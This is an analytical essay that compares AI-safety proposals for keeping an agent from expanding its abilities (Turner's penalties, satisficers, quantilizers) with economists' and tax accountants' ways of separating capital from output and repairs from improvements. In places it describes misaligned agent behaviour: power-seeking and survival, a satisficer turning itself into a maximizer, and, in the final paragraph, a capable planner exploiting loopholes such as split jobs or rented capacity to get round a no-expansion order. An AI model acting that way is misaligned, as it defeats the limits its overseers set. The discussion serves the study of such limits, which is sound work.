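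The test does not help when the task is open-ended. The manager in the original example wanted as many paperclips as possible, and every machine up to the ninth increases the discounted total. The test would therefore allow all eight extra machines, although the manager's order ruled them out. An owner who wants the most that one machine can produce needs a capacity cap.

Tasks with a definite end can become open-ended when success is uncertain. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) mentions an agent that has built its ten paperclips and obsessively counts them. If each count has an independent one-in-ten chance of missing an error, the chance that an error survives n counts is 1 in 10ⁿ. Another count always lowers that chance a little, and a more accurate counting machine would lower it too.

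The same is true of spare capacity. Suppose the workshop's machine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during the month, and a spare with the same independent risk would let the agent complete the order anyway. The spare reduces the chance of missing the order from 10 percent to 1 percent. In nine months out of ten the agent never uses it, but it would be unreasonable to forbid it for that reason, because nobody knows at the start of the month whether the first machine will fail. We should therefore apply the test to the chance of success before the agent acts. But then an idle conglomerate is useful too, since it would reduce the remaining 1 percent further. The owner has to decide how much certainty is enough, and a requirement of 99 percent would allow the spare machine and nothing more.

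Another complication is that different means can replace each other. If the agent has built two machines for an order that needed only one, it could have done without either machine as long as it had the other. Designers can avoid this problem by comparing whole plans and choosing the one that adds the least ability. But if one plan needs a new machine and another needs control over a neighbour's workers, designers need some way to decide which adds less.

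### Limiting how hard an agent optimizes

Satisficing and quantilization, the two methods to which Shah compared equation 5, do not aim to keep an agent's abilities fixed.

A satisficer accepts any plan that reaches a target. Suppose that in Workshop A the target is a value of 10, and each possible plan is to build some number of extra machines and then make clips forever. Any plan that builds from 0 to 33 extra machines reaches the target. If the agent picks at random from these 34 plans, it has only a 1 in 34 chance of building none.

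The extension of Turner's theorems beyond optimal agents also covers satisficers. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate it with the video game character Pac-Man, who can die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. Whenever a scoring of the three outcomes ranks death best, swapping death's score with either fruit's makes survival better. An agent whose choices follow the scores therefore survives under most scorings, though Thorstad's objection to counting swapped goals still applies.

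Armstrong argued that a satisficer might also turn itself into a maximizer, since a maximizer would do at least as well at reaching the target. One reader illustrated this with a game show. A contestant who loses a coin toss gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. A satisficer with a target of 9 knows she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she first becomes a maximizer, she will hold out for the 10, so she expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9 and meets her target.

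Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as an alternative, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. The designers start with a distribution of possible actions, for example weighted by how likely a person is to take them. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from a top share, such as the top 10 percent. With a 10 percent cutoff, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the original distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times what it would be if the agent picked from that distribution directly.

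Suppose the designers observe 100 managers running Workshop A. Ninety add no machines, nine add one and one adds eight. The top 10 percent are the ten managers who added machines, so an agent that copies one of them at random always enlarges the workshop. The chance of eight extra machines rises from 1 percent to 10 percent, the maximum under Taylor's bound.

The bound is also weaker when the agent chooses repeatedly. Two separate choices from the top 10 percent can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a reply on the newsletter of Forethought, an AI research organisation.

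If none of the 100 managers had added a machine, the quantilizer would not add one either. It would still fetch wire in Workshop B if it had learned from people who did. It would then follow the manager's line exactly, because the people it copied had followed it.

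## Capital and output in economic theory

The managers whom a quantilizer copies would probably use economic terms to explain why they added no machines. Output is what a productive ability yields over a period, capital is whatever yields it, and investment is output that someone gives up now to have more capital later. In Workshop A, the machines are capital and the clips are output. An agent with one machine invests when it spends a step building another, because it gives up the clip it could have made in that step. On this analogy, an agent exercises a capability by producing and expands it by investing, and the manager's order forbids investment.

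### Stocks and flows

The American economist Irving Fisher tried to define these terms exactly. *The Nature of Capital and Income* (1906) treats capital as a stock that exists at an instant and income as a flow of services over a period. In the book's example, a house is capital, and the shelter or rent it provides is income. This distinction can describe Turner's idle paperclip conglomerate, which has an enormous stock of capital and a flow of only ten clips a day. But we can't use it to identify which acts enlarge the stock, because a piece of wire in the agent's hand is also a stock.

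Fisher's accounts come closer to an answer. He distinguished realized income, which is the value of the services an owner receives, from earned income, which adds any rise in the capital's value and subtracts any fall. For example, a house that will bring in $1,000 a year for 50 years is worth about $18,300 at 5 percent interest. Its value falls by about $85 in the first year, so the owner realizes $1,000 but earns only $915, which is 5 percent of $18,300. As long as the owner foresees the income and the interest rate stays the same, earned income equals the interest on the capital.

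Fisher thought it a serious mistake to tax earned income, which counts rises in capital as income and subtracts falls. His reasons also apply to a penalty on gaining ability. He imagined three brothers who each inherit $10,000 and can get 5 percent interest. The first draws $500 a year forever. The second lets the money double, which takes about 14 years, and then draws $1,000 a year. The third draws $2,000 a year and runs out within six years. A 10 percent tax on realized income, the money they draw, has a present value of $1,000 for each brother. A 10 percent tax on earned income has a present value of $1,000 for the first, $1,714 for the second and $158 for the third.

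Turner's penalties on gains in V* resemble this second tax. A tax on reward alone leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, because it only changes the unit, but a tax on gains makes plans that involve waiting less attractive. Turner wanted that effect for machines and conquests. Fisher objected that the effect extends much further. American forest owners had to pay tax on each year's growth, so they felled trees they should have left standing.

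### Keeping capital intact

An order not to invest also requires a way to tell whether capital has grown. *Value and Capital* (Hicks, 1946; first published in 1939) defines a person's income as the most they can consume in a week and still expect to be as well off at the end as at the beginning. If they consume less than that, they can expect to end the week better off, so the definition uses how well off they were at the start as a baseline.

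Hicks tried three ways to define "as well off" exactly. The first keeps the money value of the person's prospects constant. This fails when interest rates are about to change. Suppose a fortune of about £10,000 earns £10 this week but will earn nearly £20 in every later week. An owner who spends £10 this week has the same fortune next Monday, but can then spend almost twice as much each week. The second version therefore uses the amount the owner can spend this week and again in every later week. The third corrects that amount for expected changes in prices, which requires a price index, and Hicks found no fully satisfactory way to choose one.

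He then doubted the whole idea. People can only choose between prospects available on the same Monday, so their choices can't show whether one prospect this Monday and another next Monday are equally good. Hicks concluded that income and saving were "bad tools, which break in our hands" and that theorists should explain behaviour without them.

This is also a difficulty for V*. A planner chooses among acts available in the same state, and never has to choose between being in state s now and being in state s′ one step later. A designer can therefore move reward in time, and so change the rise from V*(s) to V*(s′), without affecting any choice.

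Hicks found a version of income that accountants can measure. Once the week is over, income equals consumption plus the increase in the value of the person's property. But this figure includes windfalls, and it is known too late to guide the week's decisions. In Workshop A, a machine that a neighbour unexpectedly delivers is a windfall of 4.30. A rule about what the agent may do should not count this windfall, even though it should appear in a record of how the workshop's wealth changed.

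Economists had a related dispute about what has to stay the same when an owner keeps capital intact. Arthur Pigou, a Cambridge economist, thought it was the physical equipment. If a new electric lighting plant makes a nearby gas plant less valuable without physically altering it, he argued, the fall in value is not a loss of capital. Friedrich Hayek thought that owners care about equipment only for what they expect it to yield. They replace some kinds of equipment with others whenever conditions change, so keeping capital intact can't mean keeping the same machines.

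Hayek (1941), in *Maintaining Capital Intact*, divided Pigou's defence into a restated definition and a plea that, even if the definition failed, economists should keep looking for the definite meaning that Pigou believed lay behind the vague one. Turner defended his own concept in much the same way when he admitted that his formulas were imperfect.

The two readings imply different instructions for the factory manager. Suppose that clips lose half their value and the agent in Workshop A has one machine. On Pigou's reading its capital is intact, so a second machine would be an expansion, but on Hayek's reading a second machine would only restore the half of the yield that was lost. The readings switch places in Shah's question about buying steel that leads to fewer defective clips. The equipment stays the same, so there is no growth on Pigou's reading, but there is on Hayek's because the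 factory yields more.

### Weitzman's theorem

In the 1970s, Martin Weitzman showed that under certain conditions consumption and investment add up to something exact. Weitzman (1976), in *On the Welfare Significance of National Product in a Dynamic Economy*, considered net national product, which is consumption C plus net investment I valued at a price p. This is a shadow price, meaning the amount that one more unit of capital would add to the value of the best plan, measured in units of consumption. If ρ (rho) is the discount rate, the theorem says that

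C(t) + p(t)I(t) = ρ ∫ₜ^∞ e^(−ρ(u−t)) C(u) du.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of consumption at every time u from now on, with more weight on the near future. It equals the constant level of consumption that would be worth as much as the path the economy will follow.

Mukoyama (2021) gives a short derivation in *Weitzman (1976)*. On the best path, a unit of investment earns the return ρ, so net product Y grows at the rate ρpI, which equals ρ(Y − C). Solving that equation gives the average above. If consumption will stay constant, net investment is zero and net product equals consumption, but if consumption will rise, net product must already be higher than consumption. In the sum C + pI, the first term measures current consumption and the second measures how much room there is for consumption to grow.

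The theorem needs strong assumptions, which Weitzman (2016), in *Some Theoretical Connections Among Wealth, Income, Sustainability, and Accounting*, calls "heroic". It assumes a constant rate of return and a single consumption good, which can also be read as the payoff of some other system, much like reward. The accounts must include every kind of capital at its proper price, in principle even know-how and the results of research. A cancer laboratory's understanding of tumours would count as capital if anyone knew how to price it.

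For net product to track welfare, technology also must not improve in ways that the accounts leave out. Weitzman and Löfgren (1997), in *On the Welfare Significance of Green Accounting as Taught by Parable*, roughly estimate that unrecorded technical progress would raise the correct figure for the United States about 40 percent above net product. Dasgupta (2008), in *The Welfare Economic Theory of Green National Accounts*, argues that the claim that net product tracks welfare is false on some readings and very hard to apply on others. He prefers a measure of wealth at shadow prices.

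### The same sum for a single step

A planning agent has a simpler version of the theorem. When the best act a leads to one known state s′, subtracting γV*(s) from both sides of the familiar identity V*(s) = R(s,a) + γV*(s′) gives

(1 − γ)V*(s) = R(s,a) + γ[V*(s′) − V*(s)].

The left-hand side is the constant reward per step that would be worth as much as the agent's whole plan. On the right, the reward corresponds to consumption and the discounted change in V* to net investment. The equation rearranges the earlier one, in which growth in V* is interest minus withdrawals.

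| Step in the best plan | (1 − γ)V* | Reward | Net investment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: build, at k = 1 | 3.87 | 0 | 3.87 |
| A: build, at k = 8 | 8.10 | 0 | 8.10 |
| A: make, at k = 9 | 9.00 | 9 | 0 |
| B: fetch | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| B: bend | 0.53 | 1 | −0.47 |

At k = 1 the equation reads 3.87 = 0 + 3.87, so a step of building is all investment. At k = 9 the agent consumes everything it produces and its capital stays the same. The manager would describe the two steps the same way.

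The figure of 3.87 clips is only an equivalent, since a workshop with one machine can't make that many in a step. Weitzman and Löfgren likewise point out that their measure isn't the highest constant level of consumption an economy could achieve.

Under the manager's order, the best permitted plan at k = 1 is to make clips for ever. That plan is worth 10, and the equation becomes 1 = 1 + 0.

Weitzman's proof assumes that there are no increasing returns, but in Workshop A each extra machine is worth more than the one before. The first raises V* by 4.30 and the eighth by 9, so no single price per machine would value all eight correctly. The equation for one step still holds because it uses the value of the whole workshop before and after the step, not a price per machine.

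### Wire as working capital

The table also classes fetching wire as pure investment, and economists would agree. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, Keynes counted a firm's stocks of finished goods and unfinished goods, which he called working capital, as part of its capital equipment. By this convention, a workshop invests when it takes in wire and runs down its capital when it bends the wire. Bending produces a clip worth 1 but uses up 0.47 of capital, so the net product of that step is 0.53. An order not to invest, if taken literally, would forbid anyone to fill the wire rack.

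But economists don't usually look at one step at a time. Over a fetch and a bend, net investment is 0.47 − 0.47 = 0, and the two net products add up to exactly one clip. A machine built in Workshop A is still there when the clips are finished, so its contribution doesn't cancel. An order to avoid net investment over two steps would therefore permit fetching wire and forbid building the machine. But whoever gives the order has to know that a clip takes two steps, just as a designer had to know it to choose an even-numbered time limit.

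Large factories reduce the problem. Fisher described a weaving mill with 20 looms at evenly spaced stages of wear. One loom wears out each year and the owner replaces it, so the value of the whole mill stays level although every loom is losing value. The same happens with wire if we put two benches in Workshop B, each with its own worker, and start with wire on only one. At every step, one worker fetches while the other bends. Together the benches are always worth 5.26 + 4.74 = 10, they produce one clip per step, and net investment is zero at every step.

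Fisher used overlapping processes like these to reconcile two economists of his time. John Bates Clark compared the income and costs of a whole stock of capital at one moment, while Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk followed a single investment from its cost to its later return. By Clark's method, the two benches show steady production and no investment, but by Böhm-Bawerk's, a worker makes an investment each time he or she fetches wire. The manager probably thinks of the factory in Clark's way, which may be why the order sounds clearer for a busy factory than for an agent with one piece of wire. But if both benches begin empty, the first fetch is an investment that nothing offsets.

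Economists also have a distinction that doesn't depend on the timing. Adam Smith separated fixed capital, such as machines, from circulating capital, such as materials. O'Driscoll's *Economics as a Coordination Problem* quotes Smith's observation that fixed capital yields nothing without circulating capital to support it. Under this distinction, the manager's order could mean that the agent may add no fixed capital but may use as much circulating capital as the existing machines need. This reading gives the right answer in both workshops because it relies on the physical fact that making clips uses up the wire but not the machine.

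The boundary is less clear for things that last an intermediate length of time. In *The Nature of Capital and Income*, Fisher mocked attempts to define capital by how long it lasts, asking whether it should include only wealth whose use extends beyond seventeen days. Suppose Workshop B has a shelf and someone delivers ten pieces of wire. The agent can now make ten clips in the next ten steps instead of five, and V* rises from 4.74 to 8.16. The wire is circulating capital, but it doubles the workshop's output until it runs out. The machine that wears out after four clips is fixed capital by Smith's distinction, though it may not last as long as the wire.

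### Whose prices

Unlike Shah's definitions, the economic analogy lets one act be partly use and partly expansion, and it gives the size of each part. This requires a consumption good that people can observe and prices they can agree on. A clip meets the first condition if the reward arrives when the clip is finished.

Prices are harder to separate from goals. In a market, people with different aims buy and sell the same machine, so an accountant can record its price without asking what the owner wants. An agent alone in a workshop has only its own shadow prices, which come from V* and therefore depend on its goal. If it wants hooks and the machine makes only clips, building the machine is not an investment. Weitzman (2000), in *The linearised Hamiltonian as comprehensive NDP*, shows that the scale of these prices is also arbitrary when people value consumption through a utility function.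 He fixes the scale by making a small amount of extra consumption today worth exactly its price, but the prices still depend on what people want.

A designer could use prices from a real market. If a machine costs five clips and a piece of wire costs a tenth of a clip, a limit on the market value of the agent's property can allow the wire and rule out the machine. But control over a neighbour's workers isn't sold by the unit, so it has no market price. A very capable agent might also come to dominate the market for wire, and its own purchases would then set the price the designer used to judge it.

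Even with agreed prices, economists have disagreed about whether "the amount of capital" is a meaningful quantity. In 1953, Joan Robinson of the University of Cambridge complained that students learned to treat output as depending on labour and capital without asking what units capital was measured in. *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?* (Cohen and Harcourt, 2003) describes the dispute that followed, mainly between economists in Cambridge, England, and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

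Economists can't add a loom to a lorry in physical units, so they add the values of the equipment instead. The value may be what the equipment cost to produce or what its future output is worth now. Both calculations involve time, so they need an interest rate. Yet the simple theory was supposed to explain the interest rate by the amount of capital.

Paul Samuelson, one of the American participants, showed the consequences with two ways of making champagne from labour and free grapes. In method A, seven units of labour make brandy, which becomes champagne two periods after the work begins. In method B, two units of labour make grape juice, which ripens into wine. Two periods after the work begins, six more units of labour turn the wine into champagne, which is ready at the end of the third period. The table gives the cost of one unit of champagne, including interest. The last two columns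 give the value of the unfinished goods in a cellar that completes one unit of champagne per period, measured just after the workers finish that period's work.

| Interest per period | Cost, A | Cost, B | Unfinished goods, A | Unfinished goods, B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 7.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| 75% | 21.4 | 21.2 | 19.3 | 17.6 |
| 150% | 43.8 | 46.3 | 24.5 | 25.5 |

Method A is cheaper when interest is below 50 percent or above 100 percent, and B is cheaper in between, so a falling interest rate doesn't move the choice of method in a single direction. The last two columns show a more direct problem for anyone who wants to forbid an increase in capital. A cellar that uses method A contains more capital than one that uses B at 75 percent interest and less at 150 percent, although neither cellar's physical goods change with the rate. These rates correspond to discount factors of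 0.57 and 0.4, so two owners who differed only in patience could disagree about whether changing from A to B would increase the cellar's capital.

Samuelson conceded in 1966 that the simple relation between capital and interest does not hold in general. His colleague Robert Solow continued to defend single-good models as useful approximations for studying real economies. Cohen and Harcourt think the English side won the theoretical argument about adding up capital, but that the two sides never agreed on how much it mattered.

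The dispute does not arise for Workshop A because its machines are identical and make only one product, so anyone can count them. If an owner replaced one large press with three small ones, counting the machines would not settle whether the workshop had grown.

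## How accountants separate repairs from improvements

Accountants have to decide cases like the presses because tax bills depend on them. In the United States, a business that repairs a machine can usually deduct the cost from its taxable income in the same year. If it improves the machine, it must capitalize the cost, adding it to the machine's recorded value and deducting it gradually as depreciation. Owners therefore have a reason to call improvements repairs, because an earlier deduction is worth more. At 5 percent interest, ten yearly deductions of $1,000, starting now, are worth about $8,100 today, compared with $10,000 for a single immediate deduction.

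The Internal Revenue Service needed several attempts to define the difference between repairs and improvements. Its 2008 proposal, *Guidance Regarding Deduction and Capitalization of Expenditures Related to Tangible Property*, withdrew an earlier proposal. In 2011, the agency withdrew the 2008 version and issued temporary regulations, which it replaced in 2013 with final regulations under the same title.

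### Three tests for an improvement

The Internal Revenue Service's *§ 1.263(a)–3* (2020) sets out three tests. Work that meets any one of them is an improvement.

| Test | Work that counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Betterment | Corrects a material defect from before the owner acquired the property, adds materially to its size or capacity, or should materially raise its productivity, efficiency, strength, quality or output | Reinforcing a factory floor to hold 50 percent more weight |
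| Restoration | Among other things, replaces a major component, revives property that had stopped functioning, or rebuilds it to like-new condition after its class life | Shoring up a farm building that had become too unsound for storage |
| New use | Adapts the property to a use that doesn't fit the owner's ordinary use of it when it went into service | Turning a manufacturing building into a showroom |

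The class life is a standard period that the tax code assigns to each kind of property.

Only the first test is close to Turner's idea of becoming more able. A restoration gives owners back something they had lost, and a factory that becomes a showroom may produce nothing. The tax meaning of "improvement" is broader because capitalizing is meant to spread a cost over the years that benefit from it, and a new roof lasts for years even if it is no better than the old one.

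The regulation also has a safe harbour for routine maintenance, which spares owners the three tests if they meet simpler conditions. The work must recur, result from the owner's own use of the property, and keep it in its ordinary working condition. When the property goes into service, the owner must also reasonably expect to do the work more than once during its class life, or within ten years for a building. A chemical producer that replaces the linings of its containers about every three years can use the safe harbour because the class life is 12 years, even though the linings make up 60 percent of each container. A rancher who planned to service irrigation canals every three years, but left them until they stopped working in the sixth, can't use it, even though the work is much the same as the planned servicing.

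### Dredging a channel

In one series of examples, a harbour owner buys a channel 10 feet deep and dredges it to 20 feet so that larger barges can use it. Silt then reduces the depth to 18 feet, and the owner dredges back to 20. After silt reduces it to 18 feet again, the owner dredges to 25.

Whether each job deepened the channel depends on the baseline. When wear or damage has made work necessary, the regulation requires the owner to compare the property's condition after the work with its condition just before the wear or damage. For ordinary wear, the baseline is the property's condition after the owner last corrected such wear or, if the owner never has, its condition when it went into service.

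| Job | Gain over the moment before | Gain over the day of purchase | Gain under the regulation | Betterment? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10 to 20 feet | 10 | 10 | 10 | yes |
| 18 to 20 feet | 2 | 10 | 0 | no |
| 18 to 25 feet | 7 | 15 | 5 | yes |

The second job is a gain under either of the other comparisons, and also compared with doing nothing, which would leave the silt in place. It counts as upkeep only because the regulation uses the last well-kept condition as the baseline.

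That baseline works well in Workshop A. Oiling a machine that is about to fail isn't a betterment, because it restores the machine to its condition before the fault. A second machine is an addition if the agent builds it. If a neighbour delivers it unexpectedly, it is not an improvement by the agent, because the regulation covers only amounts the owner pays, so the agent would have no reason to smash the gift.

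However, the baseline rises with each improvement. Once the channel is 25 feet deep, keeping it at that depth counts as upkeep. This does no harm in tax law, since the owner has already had to capitalize the cost of deepening it. But under an order not to expand, an agent that got away with adding one machine could maintain it without breaking the order again.

### What counts as one asset

Before applying the tests, the owner has to identify the property that the work might have improved, which the regulation calls the unit of property. For most equipment, parts belong to the same unit if the owner can't put one into service without the other. A locomotive and its engine are one unit, whereas a laptop and a printer are two. The regulation divides plant used in an industrial process further, into parts that each perform a discrete and major function. A power station's boiler, turbine and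 generator are therefore separate units, but the turbine's blades are part of the turbine unit.

These boundaries can depend on the business as well as the equipment. In a commercial laundry, each washer, dryer and folder on the line is its own unit. A restaurant's tortilla machine also works like an assembly line, but it is a single unit because, under the regulation, small-scale cooking for the restaurant's own customers is not an industrial process.

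The larger the asset being tested, the more easily a given job counts as a repair. Suppose an office building has ten heating and cooling units on its roof, and the owner replaces two with models that are 10 percent more efficient. If all ten do equal work, the system becomes 2 percent more efficient. The Internal Revenue Service tests the whole system and concludes that this gain is not material. If each rooftop unit were a separate asset, the owner would have bought two new assets rather than repaired one.

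Proportions matter within a unit too. In two further examples, an owner replaces 100 of a building's 300 windows. The work counts as a repair in the first building, where the new windows cover about 8 percent of the outer surface. It counts as an improvement in the second, a modern building that is mostly glass, where they cover 30 percent. The regulation sets no percentage at which a repair becomes an improvement.

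The Internal Revenue Service's *§ 1.263(a)–2* (2015) requires owners to capitalize what they pay to acquire or produce property. The owner who replaces a large press with three small ones must therefore capitalize the cost of the new presses, even if they make fewer clips than the old press did, and doesn't have to determine whether the workshop has grown.

### The line in national accounts

Government statisticians need a similar line to measure national output. They count a factory's spending on maintenance as intermediate consumption (goods and services used up in production) and subtract it from the factory's output. They don't subtract spending on improvements, which they count as capital formation. Reclassifying $1 million of maintenance as improvements therefore raises measured GDP by $1 million.

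The UN Economic and Social Council adopted the current international standard, the *System of National Accounts 2025* (SNA 2025), in June 2025. Its general guidance on maintenance and improvements is unchanged from the previous edition, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper *Clarifications on the distinction between maintenance and capital repairs for intangible assets*, which proposes matching changes to the IMF's manual on government finance. Following the existing IMF manual, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *The treatment of major improvements to assets versus maintenance and repairs* describes maintenance as work that owners must do periodically to use an asset for its expected life, and that doesn't change the asset's performance.

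These marks don't always give the same result as the tax tests. Suppose a haulage company replaces a worn-out truck engine with a new one of the same kind. The Internal Revenue Service counts an engine as a major component, so the company must capitalize the replacement. By the statisticians' marks, the job could be maintenance if it doesn't make the truck last longer than the company originally expected.

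Another standard, *SFFAS 40*, relies partly on purpose. It applies to US federal agencies and excludes from maintenance any activities "directed towards expanding the capacity of an asset". Two agents could then do identical work and have it classified differently because one wanted a bigger factory and the other wanted only to replace a broken part.

The SNA 2025 presumes the opposite for software, data and research, treating spending on them as capital formation unless it clearly brings the owner no economic benefit. The IMF takes this to mean that work which only maintains such an asset, without improving it or extending its original working life, is intermediate consumption. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Fixing a fault in a program benefits its owner even if the program is no better than before, so most such fixes would be capital formation under the first statement but intermediate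 consumption under the second.

### The factory questions

Shah's questions to Turner about the factory manager's order can now be put to these rules.

The first was whether he could repair machines that break, and usually he could. In one of the tax examples, a machine shop replaces the damaged power switch on a drill press, which counts as a repair even though the press can't run without the switch. A new engine for a machine is less clear, as it was for the truck. If he let a machine deteriorate until it no longer worked and then got it working again, the work would be a restoration, so a manager who wanted to keep to the order would have to fix machines promptly.

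Buying another factory is capital spending under both sets of rules, even if the buyer's current machines stay as they were. For the country as a whole, though, buying an existing factory adds almost nothing to capital, because the seller's loss offsets the buyer's gain. Renting is harder to fit into the distinction because rent is ordinarily a current cost, so a manager could double production for a month by renting the factory next door without making a capital purchase.

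Longer hours don't count as an improvement either. If a shift grows from eight hours to twelve, output may rise by half, but the machines are the same and the wages for the extra hours are part of the cost of making clips. This is true whether the workers volunteered or the manager forced them. But if they spend the extra hours building a machine, the manager must capitalize their wages for those hours as part of the machine's cost.

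Propaganda fits the accounting rules worst. Companies usually deduct advertising as a current cost, and statisticians treat it as intermediate consumption, so a campaign to make people hand over their paperclips would not count as expansion. The paperclips would be gifts rather than output, and the factory's accounts would show no change in its capacity. If the campaign relied on a database of easily persuaded people, the SNA 2025 would count the database as capital, but not the messages sent using it.

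Steel, like the wire in Workshop B, becomes part of the clip. Section 263A of the tax code requires producers to include direct production costs in the cost of the product, so neither fetching wire nor buying a better grade of steel improves the factory. Modifying the machines to handle the new steel would be a betterment if the manager expected it to raise quality or output materially. How large a fall in defects is material depends on the facts. If he discovered the better steel through a research programme, the research would count as capital formation under the SNA 2025, but using the result would be a current cost.

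That last rule also applies to Shah's question about curing cancer. Curing cancer is mostly research, which counts as capital formation by default. An order to cure cancer without any capital formation would therefore rule out nearly everything a laboratory does.

### Work that does both

Sometimes an owner maintains and improves a thing in the same operation. When the harbour owner dredged from 18 feet to 25, the first two feet of dredging only removed silt. The regulation still requires the owner to capitalize the entire cost, because removing the silt directly benefited the deepening. In another example, a towboat operator makes its engines more powerful during their regular service. The operator must also capitalize the cost of the service, because the upgrade required that work. If the operator had instead installed new navigation equipment during the service, the service would have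 remained routine because the two jobs would have been unrelated.

This all-or-nothing rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure how much of the work was expansion. The American economist Theodore Schultz faced this problem with spending on people. His *Investment in Human Capital* (1961) divides such spending into three classes: pure consumption, which satisfies wants without making people more capable; pure investment, which makes people more capable without satisfying any want; and spending that does both. Schultz thought most of the relevant spending was of the third kind. A student may enjoy a course that also raises her earnings, and in a very poor country a larger meal may satisfy hunger and also let someone do more work.

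The cost of a meal or a course doesn't show how much of it was investment, so Schultz suggested estimating the investment by its yield, such as the rise in a worker's earnings. This estimate can only be made after the fact, like the version of income that Hicks thought accountants could measure.

National accountants mostly avoid the problem by convention. A draft of the new standard in the UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts 2025 full chapters* (2024) acknowledges that education can change people permanently and benefit them for many years. But the improvement becomes part of the person and can't be traded separately, so spending on education counts as consumption, and a factory's spending on training its staff is a current cost. These rules classify spending without limiting it, so a manager who follows them could still send every worker on a course. The draft also leaves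 physical exercise out of production, on the ground that "Paying someone else to take exercise is no way to keep fit," although going for a run is one of the plainest cases of using an ability and increasing it at the same time.

In Schultz's examples, an owner could at least refuse to pay for a course or a meal. Kenneth Arrow, another American economist, studied improvement that needs no such purchase. His paper *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962) cites the Horndal iron works in Sweden, which had no new investment for about 15 years. Output per hour of work still rose by close to 2 percent a year, or about a third over the period. He also cites a pattern in aircraft manufacturing, where the labour needed to build the Nth airframe of a given type is proportional to N^(−1/3). The eighth airframe takes half as much labour as the first, and the thousandth takes a tenth.

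Arrow's model is narrower than these cases. It measures experience by the total investment an economy has made so far, and each new machine is better than the last because its makers have learned from building the earlier ones. A machine never improves after it is built. Investors benefit later investors without being paid for it, so a competitive economy invests too little. In this model, a ban on building machines would also stop the learning, though it would not have done so at Horndal.

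A change to Workshop A shows the consequence for an agent. Suppose it can't build machines, but every step spent making clips teaches it to make 0.1 more per step from then on. With capacity k, making clips for ever is worth 10k + 9, so V* is 19 at the start and 20 after one step of work. The advantage of making a clip over waiting is then

1 + 0.9 × (20 − 19) = 1.9.

The clip itself contributes 1 and the practice contributes 0.9. We can calculate the two parts separately, but the agent can't do one without the other. A ban on gaining ability would forbid the first clip, and so would a capacity ceiling of one clip per step. An owner could instead order the agent to choose as if practice taught it nothing. The agent would still make clips, because each one is worth having, and its capacity would still double after ten steps.

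### Choosing a side of the line

Taxpayers can sometimes time their spending to fit the tax rules. One concession for small businesses lets an owner skip the improvement tests if the year's total spending on a building, including both repairs and improvements, is no more than $10,000 or 2 percent of the building's original cost, whichever is lower. For a building that cost $750,000, the limit is $10,000, so an owner who spends $10,500 in one year does not qualify. If that spending were split into two jobs of $5,250 each, one done in December and the other in January, both would qualify.

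Timing can change the result even without a spending limit. A railway that strips a freight car to its frame and rebuilds it to like-new condition 15 years after the car went into service must capitalize the cost, because the car is past its 14-year class life. After only ten years, the same rebuild doesn't count as an improvement under that test, though it may still count as one if it replaces a major component.

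In another pair of examples, the owner of an office building replaces one of its four elevators. The building, the elevator and the work are the same in both, but the replacement counts as a repair unless the owner elects on the tax return to claim a loss on the old elevator, in which case it counts as a restoration.

The Internal Revenue Service can tolerate such results because misclassifying a cost usually only changes when it is deducted. Its conventions about units, periods and purposes let millions of owners file their returns without agreeing on what a factory can do. The same conventions would be riskier in an order to a capable planner. If it had a strong reason to want more capacity, it would look for equivalents of the January job and the rented factory, and it could gain far more from them than an earlier deduction.
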